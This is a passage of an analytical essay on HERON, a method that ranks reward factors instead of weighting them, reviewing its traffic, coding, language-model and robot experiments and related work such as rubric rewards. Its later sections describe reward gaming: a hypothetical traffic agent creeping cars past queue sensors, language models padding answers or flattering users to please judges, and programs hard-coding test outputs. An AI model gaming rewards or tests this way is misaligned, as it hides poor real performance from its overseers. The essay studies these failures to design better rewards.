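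Bukharin and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a weighted sum can hide a large change in one factor. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score is also a weighted sum and can hide the same change. In 2023, they also suggested that HERON's smooth reward is easier to learn from than the raw factors. That fits the result better, but they didn't test it separately.

The scale of the reward may also matter. With 40 cars queueing at a junction, the queue term alone subtracts 20 points per reading, and the penalty almost disappears once the jam clears. Deep Q-learning often works poorly with such swings. HERON's labels don't depend on the size of a jam, and its default margin shrinks as the agent improves, so small improvements still affect the labels late in training. If scale explains the result, dividing the formula by a constant might close much of the gap. The paper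 doesn't report testing this, though it would take one line of code and wouldn't change how the formula ranks policies.

HERON's reward model may also give the agent credit for a useful action sooner. A label depends on a whole segment, so if switching the lights now shortens the queue twenty seconds later, the model can learn to reward the switch itself, before the queue drains. The advantage-like rewards that Knox and colleagues studied make learning easier for a similar reason.

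A high score on the formula also doesn't prove that drivers' trips took less time. *Hierarchically and Cooperatively Learning Traffic Signal Control* argues that the real objective is average travel time, and that queue length, waiting time and delay can diverge from it on some road networks. Bukharin and colleagues do not report travel times, though they acknowledge that traffic control has no single best reward.

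### Changing the ranking

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether different rankings produce different behaviour, as they should if a ranking is a useful way to give instructions. They ranked the number of cars passed first and put queue length, waiting time or delay second. All three agents let a similar number of cars through. Waiting time stayed stable only when it was ranked second. The agents with queue length or delay second did better on those factors than the agent with waiting time second.

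So moving one factor up the ranking changed the behaviour in roughly the intended direction. But queue length and delay probably rise and fall together, and the reported comparison doesn't show that a ranking can improve one without the other.

They also tried rankings that put cars passed, waiting time or delay first. Agents trained with each of these rankings could score higher on the formula than the agents trained with the formula itself. This makes it less likely that HERON won the main comparison through a lucky choice of ranking.

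The exception was ranking waiting time near the bottom, which made the scores unstable. Bukharin and colleagues explain that an agent that ignores waiting time may leave some cars standing for very long periods. A car stuck alone in a side lane for ten minutes adds only 1 to the queue but 10 to the waiting time, so the formula subtracts 0.5 points for the queue and 5 for the wait. In HERON, one extra car in the queue will usually fall within the margin. If waiting time is ranked last, it decides only about 2% of pairs under the default margin, assuming independent, bell-shaped factors, so the labels contain almost no information about the stuck car.

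They add that a designer can easily account for this, presumably by ranking waiting time higher. But the designer first has to notice the problem by training an agent and examining what it does, which is still trial and error, with rankings instead of weights.

### A new speed limit

To test robustness, Bukharin and colleagues changed the speed limit halfway through training, from 35 miles per hour to 25, 30, 40 or 45. They compared HERON with two agents trained on weighted sums, one using the learning rate that had worked best without a change, 0.001, and the other using a rate a hundred times smaller. The agent with the higher rate was sensitive to the change, while the one with the lower rate was steadier but learned slowly and ended with a lower reward. HERON reached a high reward at all four new limits.

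They attribute this to labels that don't depend on the factors' scale, but the experiment tests that idea only indirectly. Their rush-hour example doubles a factor, whereas a new speed limit changes how traffic moves without doubling any. One factor, delay, is also defined relative to the speed limit. HERON was ahead even when the limit never changed, so its lead after a change doesn't show that it was more robust. Testing robustness would require comparing how far each agent's score fell. A learning rate between the two extremes might also have done better than either.

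### Writing programs

In the programming experiments, a language model wrote Python programs for the 5,000 test problems in the APPS collection. Bukharin and colleagues measured Pass@K, the percentage of problems for which at least one of K submitted programs passes every test. They estimated it from 200 programs per problem, or one million per method.

The 2023 version has results for two base models, CodeT5 and its successor CodeT5+. The table shows Pass@K for both.

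| Training reward | CodeT5+, K=1 | K=10 | K=50 | CodeT5, K=1 | K=10 | K=50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 1.59 | 5.19 | 6.74 | 1.20 | 4.05 | 7.31 |
| CodeRL | 1.71 | 5.57 | 9.81 | 1.37 | 4.65 | 8.17 |
| PPOCoder | 1.23 | 4.19 | 7.62 | 1.35 | 4.46 | 8.13 |
| HERON | 1.72 | 5.71 | 10.19 | 1.28 | 4.68 | 8.55 |

(The 6.74 for imitation at K=50 repeats the figure for K=20 and is probably a misprint.)

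With CodeT5+, HERON beat the CodeRL reward by 0.01 percentage points at K=1, or half a problem out of 5,000, and by 0.38 points at K=50, or 19 problems. With the older model, HERON lost by about four problems at K=1 and won by about 19 at K=50. Bukharin and colleagues report that the gains with CodeT5+ are statistically significant for larger K, at $p<0.05$. Nearly all of the gain at K=50 came from introductory and interview-level problems. On competition problems, HERON scored 4.53 and CodeRL 4.51.

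Their explanation is that an agent trained with HERON learns a wider range of approaches. The CodeRL reward gives a high value only to programs that pass every test, while HERON's reward model can also give a high value to a program that fails some tests but looks promising. The wider range helps when the agent may submit 50 programs and can hurt when it may submit only one. This explanation fits the results with the older model well.

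The same pattern appeared on MBPP, a set of 974 basic Python problems that the models had not trained on. With the older model, HERON scored slightly lower than CodeRL at K=1 (3.50 against 3.53) and higher at K=100 (34.6 against 33.4). In the 2025 version, HERON scored higher at every reported K, including K=1 (7.40 against 6.58) and K=5 (16.54 against 16.24).

HERON also leads on filtered Pass@K, which counts only submissions that pass the example tests printed in the problem, with 9.43 against CodeRL's 8.96 at K=20. However, the 2025 figures for HERON, CodeRL and PPOCoder match the 2023 version's figures for the older model when those are truncated to two decimals, so they are not additional evidence about CodeT5+.

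The PPOCoder results suggest that some of these differences are noise. PPOCoder's reward is the CodeRL reward plus a bonus for resembling an expert's program, with the bonus multiplied by a weight that Bukharin and colleagues tuned by trying four values. At the smallest weight, 0.001, the bonus can change a reward by at most 0.001, so training should go almost exactly as it does with CodeRL. Yet the tuned PPOCoder reward scored 7.62 with CodeT5+ at K=50, 2.19 points below CodeRL's 9.81. Unless the tuning went wrong, two nearly identical rewards produced a gap about six times HERON's 0.38-point lead over CodeRL. Bukharin and colleagues do not say what their t-test compared. If it compared problems or programs, it would not capture variation between training runs.

 

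HERON had advantages besides the ranking. Its factors included the percentage of tests passed, which the CodeRL reward ignores. A hand-set reward with partial credit would have made a closer comparison. HERON also multiplied its reward by the hand-set factor $\alpha^{F(\tau)}$. In 2023, Bukharin and colleagues described HERON as "on par" with hand-set rewards for every value of $\alpha$, and said that tuning $\alpha$ could improve its performance. Part of HERON's lead may therefore come from this scaling.

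These results come from small, old models and may not carry over to the much larger ones that programmers use now. CodeT5-large has 770 million parameters, and even the best agent in the table solved only about a tenth of the problems in 50 attempts.

### Written answers

For the language-model experiment, Bukharin and colleagues trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, on the rated answers in HelpSteer. Four automatic judges (three reward models and Claude 3 Sonnet) then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won.

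| Method | RLHF-Flow | PairRM | Eurus-7B | Claude 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 54.7 | 58.5 | 53.7 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| Decaying weights | 59.2 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| HERON with DPO | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 64.6 |

The paper reports HERON's average as 64.57, but the four scores average 64.07. Either way, HERON leads by at least seven points, and it wins with every judge.

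Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the comparison tree captures human principles better than a weighted sum does. But HERON used DPO, while both weighted sums used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that raises the probability of answers in proportion to their reward. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the training algorithm.

The models trained on the two weighted sums both used REINFORCE, but only the decaying weights reflected the ranking. Adding the ranking raised the average by one point, but two of the four judges preferred the model with equal weights. If the ranking matters so little under REINFORCE, much of HERON's lead may come from DPO. Researchers could check this by running DPO on pairs labelled with a weighted sum of the same five ratings.

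Claude, rather than people, judged the answers. It was told to choose the most correct, helpful and harmless response, although harmlessness is not one of HelpSteer's five factors.

### Simulated robots

The robot experiments test HERON where the factors have no obvious order. In the Ant task, the factors are whether the robot is alive, its progress towards a goal, whether its joints are at their limits and whether its feet collide. The reference reward is a weighted sum. The table shows average scores on a scale where 1 is roughly the best result, with the reported spread in brackets.

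| Trained on | Ant | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reward | 0.99 (0.00) | 0.86 (0.01) | 0.94 (0.10) | 1.00 (0.01) |
| Geometric weights | 0.88 (0.02) | 0.72 (0.05) | 0.61 (0.04) | 0.99 (0.00) |
| HERON | 1.00 (0.01) | 0.78 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.04) | 1.00 (0.00) |

HERON clearly exceeds the weighted sum only on Ant, although Bukharin and colleagues write that it always scores higher. On Hopper, the gap is about as large as the spread, and on Half-Cheetah and Pendulum the two are practically tied. In this table, HERON matches the reference reward only on Ant, whereas Bukharin and colleagues reported in 2023 that it did so on two of the three robots.

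On Half-Cheetah, HERON also tied with a weighted sum that may have been badly tuned. HERON and the geometric weights used only two factors there, the robot's potential (a measure of its progress) and its power use. With two factors, a weighted sum has only one ratio to tune. If the reference reward contains only these factors, some ratio reproduces it exactly and should train an agent that scores about 0.94. The tuned weighted sum reached 0.61, which would mean that either the search didn't include a suitable ratio or the normalisation interfered.

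### Training time and tuning

On average, HERON took 25% longer to train than a weighted sum, mostly because of the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues consider this reasonable because tuning weights usually requires many training runs.

The researchers used the traffic light task to compare how much tuning each method needed. One version of HERON received the full ranking, and another received only the three most important factors without their order, leaving six possible orders. Both did significantly better than weighted sums given the same amount of tuning. The researchers also tuned the six weights freely with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results of earlier runs to choose what to try next. This also produced strong agents, but it took 5 to 15 times as many tuning iterations as HERON. Each HERON run takes 25% longer, so Bayesian optimisation took about 4 to 12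 times as much computing time.

The result favors HERON on the resources it requires but weakens another argument for it. If freely tuned weights can train strong agents, a weighted sum is an adequate form for the traffic reward, and the difficulty is finding the weights.

Both kinds of tuning need a score for each trained agent, which here came from the formula. In a city without a reference reward, someone would have to judge every attempt. A ranking that works the first time would then save a lot of effort, but the rankings with waiting time near the bottom did not.

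### Margins from zero to two

Bukharin and colleagues found that margins between zero and two standard deviations all worked well. That makes HERON easier to use but also raises the question of how much the lower factors contribute.

With a margin of zero, the top factor decides almost every pair unless it takes only a few values. With a margin of two standard deviations and independent, normally distributed factors, the top factor decides only about 16% of pairs, the second decides about 13%, and about 36% tie on all six factors. If agents trained on these two very different sets of labels score about equally well, either the score depends little on the lower factors or the factors are so closely correlated that the top one can substitute for the rest.

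The instability when waiting time is ranked low shows that the order matters in some cases. Comparison with an agent trained on the top-ranked factor alone would help to show how much. Bukharin and colleagues trained such single-factor policies but reported results only for combinations of them. For traffic lights, a single-factor agent would be a strong baseline, since Zheng and colleagues used queue length as their entire reward.

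### Human comparisons, without humans

The only test of HERON against trajectory comparisons was on Pendulum, with simulated comparisons that favored the trajectory with the higher reference reward. Bukharin and colleagues varied the number of comparison labels while keeping the number of HERON labels constant, and found that HERON could do as well. They caution that this isn't guaranteed in other environments.

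Pendulum is a poor test of which approach trains better agents. Even the geometric weights scored 0.99 there, so almost any sensible reward seems to work, and a better method can't show its advantage. The labels were also simulated, so they contained neither the mistakes people make nor the knowledge people can add beyond the measured factors.

HERON also had an advantage in the 2023 control tasks, Pendulum and a car that must climb a hill, because Bukharin and colleagues ranked the factors by the size of their weights in the known reference reward. Over ten random seeds, agents trained with HERON nearly matched agents trained on that reward. This shows that a correct ranking can be enough on simple tasks, but nobody had to come up with the ranking without the reference reward. Ranking by weight also ignores how much each factor varies, which is the mistake the car buyer made.

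The researchers chose the rankings in every experiment, so the claim that HERON makes reward design accessible to people without expertise in reinforcement learning remains untested.

### Later work

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of HERON's results, although the 2023 paper links to the code. The closest later work is a study of traffic lights by Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*. They mention one line of earlier research that compares segments on ranked objectives until a clear difference appears, but they have a language model compare the segments instead.

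A person first describes the objectives and priorities in ordinary language. In one scenario, the instruction was to reduce carbon emissions while keeping the number of cars passed the same or only slightly lower. A program turns each segment into text, and GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, assesses both segments on each objective, then chooses one or declines to choose. The rest resembles HERON's loop, which fits a reward model to the labels and updates it as the agent learns. A ranking can't express an instruction like "only slightly lower", which limits how much of one factor the agent may give up for another.

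Zhao and colleagues tested this on a single simulated junction with 600 cars an hour on each east-west lane and 200 on each north-south lane. In the emissions scenario, their agent did better than agents trained on one objective but worse than an agent trained on a weighted sum of the two. Weights were easier to set by hand here than in HERON's traffic experiments, because two objectives need only one ratio and HERON's experiments had six factors.

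## What happens when the factors are incomplete or can be gamed

The formulas used to score the traffic and robot agents combined the same kinds of measured factors that HERON ranked, so those experiments couldn't reveal a missing factor. A city has no such formula, and its residents care about things its sensors don't record.

Bukharin and colleagues accept that HERON is unsuitable when the factors are insufficient, and would collect human comparisons instead. Someone who favours comparisons can reply that the factors are almost never sufficient. An engineer could test this for a given task by watching fifty pairs that HERON discards as ties and whose readings are nearly identical. If she keeps preferring, for example, the recordings in which pedestrians wait for green, the list lacks a factor. If she has no preference, the list probably covers what she cares about, at least for the behaviour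 recorded so far.

### Cars that never quite stop

A complete list of factors can still fail if an agent finds a way to improve a factor's reading without improving the traffic. Suppose an agent switches the lights so often that cars on both roads keep creeping forward at just over 0.1 m/s. Few cars then count as queueing or waiting, but hardly any get through. The table uses the weights of the tuned traffic formula to compare an invented minute of this switching with a minute of ordinary control.

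| Total over 12 readings | Weight | Ordinary control | Creeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | −0.5 | 60 | 24 |
| Waiting time | −0.5 | 24 | 6 |
| Delay | −0.5 | 24 | 44 |
| Emergency stops | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Light changes | −1 | 2 | 12 |
| Cars passed | +1 | 30 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | −26 | −43 |

If the city ranks queue length first with a margin of 20, the rule selects creeping because its queue total is 36 lower. It does so without comparing the delay, the light changes or the 24 cars that failed to get through. The weighted sum includes all of these and scores ordinary control 17 points higher. HERON's loop is unlikely to correct the mistake, because once the agent has learned to creep, nearly all the new segments show creeping, and the rule compares them with one another.

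The weighted sum can also fail. If ordinary control had a queue total of 100 and the other readings stayed the same, it would score −46 and creeping would score higher. Nothing limits how much a single factor can add to a weighted sum, so a large enough fake gain can outweigh any real loss.

Ranking limits the harm from a gameable factor when the factor that the trick damages is ranked first. If cars passed is ranked first with a margin of 8, ordinary control beats the trick by 30 cars to 6, and would still win if its queue total were a thousand. The agent could then use the trick only where the two tie on cars passed, so it would give up at most eight cars. Fitting the reward model weakens this protection because the fitted reward behaves more like a weighted sum, but a lower factor still decides only the comparisons that the higher factors leave tied.

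This gives the designer a reason to rank factors by how hard they are to fake, which may not be their order of importance. Drivers may care more about waiting time than about the number of cars that get through, but that number is much harder to fake. Moving waiting time down the list is also risky, since it led to unstable agents in HERON's traffic experiments.

The programming experiments may show the same effect. Both HERON and PPOCoder used a program's resemblance to an expert's program as a factor, which is a stand-in for quality. On the MBPP problems, the older model solved 17.30% within ten attempts when trained with the CodeRL reward, which does not include resemblance. It solved 16.43% with HERON and 15.92% with PPOCoder. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that rewarding resemblance made the models overfit to the original training problems. HERON ranked resemblance last, while PPOCoder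 added it to the reward, so HERON's smaller drop is consistent with a low rank limiting the harm. With the newer base model, though, HERON beat CodeRL at every reported number of attempts while still using resemblance.

### When the factors are other models' opinions

A sensor at a junction at least counts real cars. In language-model training, the factors are often ratings from people or from another model, and the trained model can exploit systematic errors in those ratings. In the best-known example, many reward models favour long answers, so language models trained on them write more than they need to.

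Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, found that most of their factors rose with verbosity. Their reward model predicts 19 ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity itself. It then corrects each rating $r_i$ by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity rating:

$$r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}} .$$

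Each $\lambda_i$ is chosen so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity over a reference set of answers. Suppose $\lambda_i$ is 0.3 for helpfulness. A long answer rated 4 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity drops to 2.8, while a short one rated 3.5 and 1 drops only to 3.2, so the short answer now ranks higher. The correction works on average for the reference answers, but a language model in training may start writing much longer answers than any of those, and the same $\lambda_i$ could then be too small.

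A small network called the gate takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each of the 19 factors. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. This is meant to make safety count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer and count for little in a maths problem, which no fixed ranking allows. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ten datasets of preferences between pairs of answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Because the gate takes only the prompt as input, a language model can't shift the weights in its favour by changing its answer.

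On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model clearly outperformed the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model they had built it from. It also beat GPT-4 used as a judge and came close to a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

### Weights from the spread of ratings

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated the weights without training a gate or asking anyone for a ranking. They used GPT-4 to help choose ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping people by race, gender or sexual orientation. The language model Llama3-70B-Instruct rated the answers in about 70,000 pairs on every rule, and a smaller reward model learned to predict the ratings.

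Li and colleagues noticed that the rules with the most evenly spread ratings agreed least often with people's choices. They measured the spread by entropy,

$$H=-\sum_z p_z\log p_z ,$$

where $p_z$ is the share of answers with rating $z$. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to $e^{-H/2}$. A rule whose ratings spread evenly over five values has an entropy of 1.61. One that gives 90% of answers the top rating and the rest the next one down has an entropy of about 0.33, and gets 1.9 times the weight.

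The table shows how often three ways of weighting the rules picked the better answer on RewardBench's safety tasks.

| Weighting | Questions to refuse ("Do Not Answer") | Harmless questions that sound dangerous | All five safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 79.4% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| Learned gate | 77.2% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 91.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

Most of ENCORE's lead over equal weights comes from the first column. The learned gate did slightly better on the harmless questions, where GPT-4o, judging the answers directly, reached 95.6%. ENCORE scored 83.1% overall with a different base model, compared with 77.7% for equal weights and 80.6% for random weights.

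Entropy can't measure how important a rule is, and it's an imperfect guide even to reliability. Suppose one rule gives every preferred answer a 5 and every rejected answer a 1. It ranks every pair correctly, but half its ratings are 5s and half are 1s, so its entropy is 0.69. A rule that gives every answer a 5 has an entropy of zero and gets more weight, although it can't distinguish any two answers. Li and colleagues prove that a high-entropy rule gets little weight when the weights are learned, but the proof assumes that such a rule rates good answers no higher than bad ones. The first rule breaks that assumption. The strong correlation comes from these ten rules and these datasets, and may not hold for others.

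These accuracy tests, like those of Wang and colleagues, use existing answers. Neither group reports training a language model on the combined reward, which is when exploitation would begin. ENCORE also calculates its weights beforehand, so a heavily weighted rule would keep its weight even if it turned out to be easy to satisfy with empty phrases.

### A threshold before the details

The reward that Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALaRM*, designed does have an order of priority, with two levels. First comes a general score $h$ from an existing reward model, UltraRM-13B. A score $f$ for one particular aspect of the answer counts only if $h$ reaches a threshold $c$. Leaving out a tuned weight on $h$, the reward is

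$$R=\begin{cases}h & \text{if } h<c\\ h+\sigma(f) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For question answering, they set $c$ at 0.6 standard deviations above the average, which about 30% of sampled answers exceeded.

The logistic function is always positive, so crossing the threshold can only raise the reward. With the checklist reward in *EvoIdeator*, by contrast, meeting one more primary item can cut an idea's reward from 7 points to 4, so a model in training could learn to leave that item unmet.

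Above the threshold, ALaRM works like a weighted sum. An answer with a general score of $h=0.7$ and $\sigma(f)=0.9$ gets 1.6, so it beats an answer with $h=1.2$ and $\sigma(f)=0.3$, which gets 1.5 despite its better general score. Under HERON's rule, the second answer would win if the 0.5 difference in general score exceeded the margin.

Lai and colleagues considered four aspects: relevance, factual accuracy, completeness and length. They checked how often each one ranked two answers differently from the general score, and kept only factual accuracy, which differed least often. This makes training more stable, but it removes the aspects most likely to add information missing from the general score.

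Unlike the other two groups, the ALaRM researchers trained language models on their reward, with three runs per method, and had GPT-3.5 compare the answers. ALaRM won 59.1% of its comparisons with a model trained on the general score alone, but only 49.2% against a model trained on factual accuracy alone. The best test of whether the threshold helped is the comparison with a model trained on the plain sum of the two scores. ALaRM won 54.0% of those comparisons, with a reported spread of 5.9 points. GPT-3.5 may have favoured longer answers, since the factual-accuracy model's answers averaged 117 tokens (words or parts of words) and the general-score model's averaged 88. The share of statements that passed the factual check was 0.752 with ALaRM and 0.738 with the plain sum. The threshold may have helped a little, but these results can't establish that it did.

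### Rubrics and vetoes

Since 2025, more developers have used rubrics to train language models. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge model applies to each answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, the person who writes the rubric sorts the criteria into these ordered categories, and the researchers assign each category a fixed weight. In another, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score, deciding for itself how to trade off the criteria.

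A rubric is easier to read than a neural reward model, but also easier to satisfy superficially. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) reports that models in training soon exploited lenient criteria, for example by praising the user's question or their own answer. The researchers examined answers with suspiciously high scores and wrote another rubric describing these tricks. If an answer failed a critical criterion such as this one, it lost its credit for everything else. They report that training then became more stable and could run longer.

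A veto in effect ranks one factor first and doesn't let high scores on the other factors make up for failing it. The veto helped here, but the researchers had to find the tricks before they could write the criterion, so it doesn't protect against tricks nobody has noticed yet.

### A human comparison at the top of the tree

People can notice tricks that game the reward factors without having described them in advance. This is the appeal of putting a person's judgement first in the comparison tree, as Bukharin and colleagues suggested, with measured factors such as unit tests or grammar checkers below it. Suppose one program solves a problem and another recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Both pass every test, so the tests can't separate them, but a person who reads the code can prefer the one that solves the problem. If the person finds two programs equally good, the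 tree compares them on the tests and the other factors.

The proposal doesn't say how to get enough human comparisons for the first level. A thousand segments form 499,500 pairs. If people compare 700 of them and the measured factors label the rest, the human answers make up 0.14% of the data and may have almost no effect on the reward model. Each human answer would need about 700 times the weight of a factor-based label for the two groups to have equal influence.

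A designer could instead fit a reward model to the human answers and use its score as the top factor, with a margin. This would label every pair without asking a person about each one, but the agent could again game the top factor. The design would also resemble ALaRM, whose first level is a reward model rather than a fresh human judgement.

Human mistakes also matter more at the top of the ranking, because no lower factor can overrule them. One remedy would be to ask two people and treat disagreement as a tie. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and are right on 94% of those. The measured factors would decide the other 32% of pairs. Assuming independence is optimistic, since the same trick may well fool both people.

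Bukharin and colleagues report no test of the human-first tree, and the discussion in the 2025 version, *Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, no longer mentions it. For a simple test in the traffic simulator, researchers could remove waiting time from the ranking but keep it in the reference reward, then have simulated people who know the full formula compare a few hundred pairs. Counting the answers needed to stop the agent from leaving cars stranded would show how much feedback it takes to make up for one missing factor.
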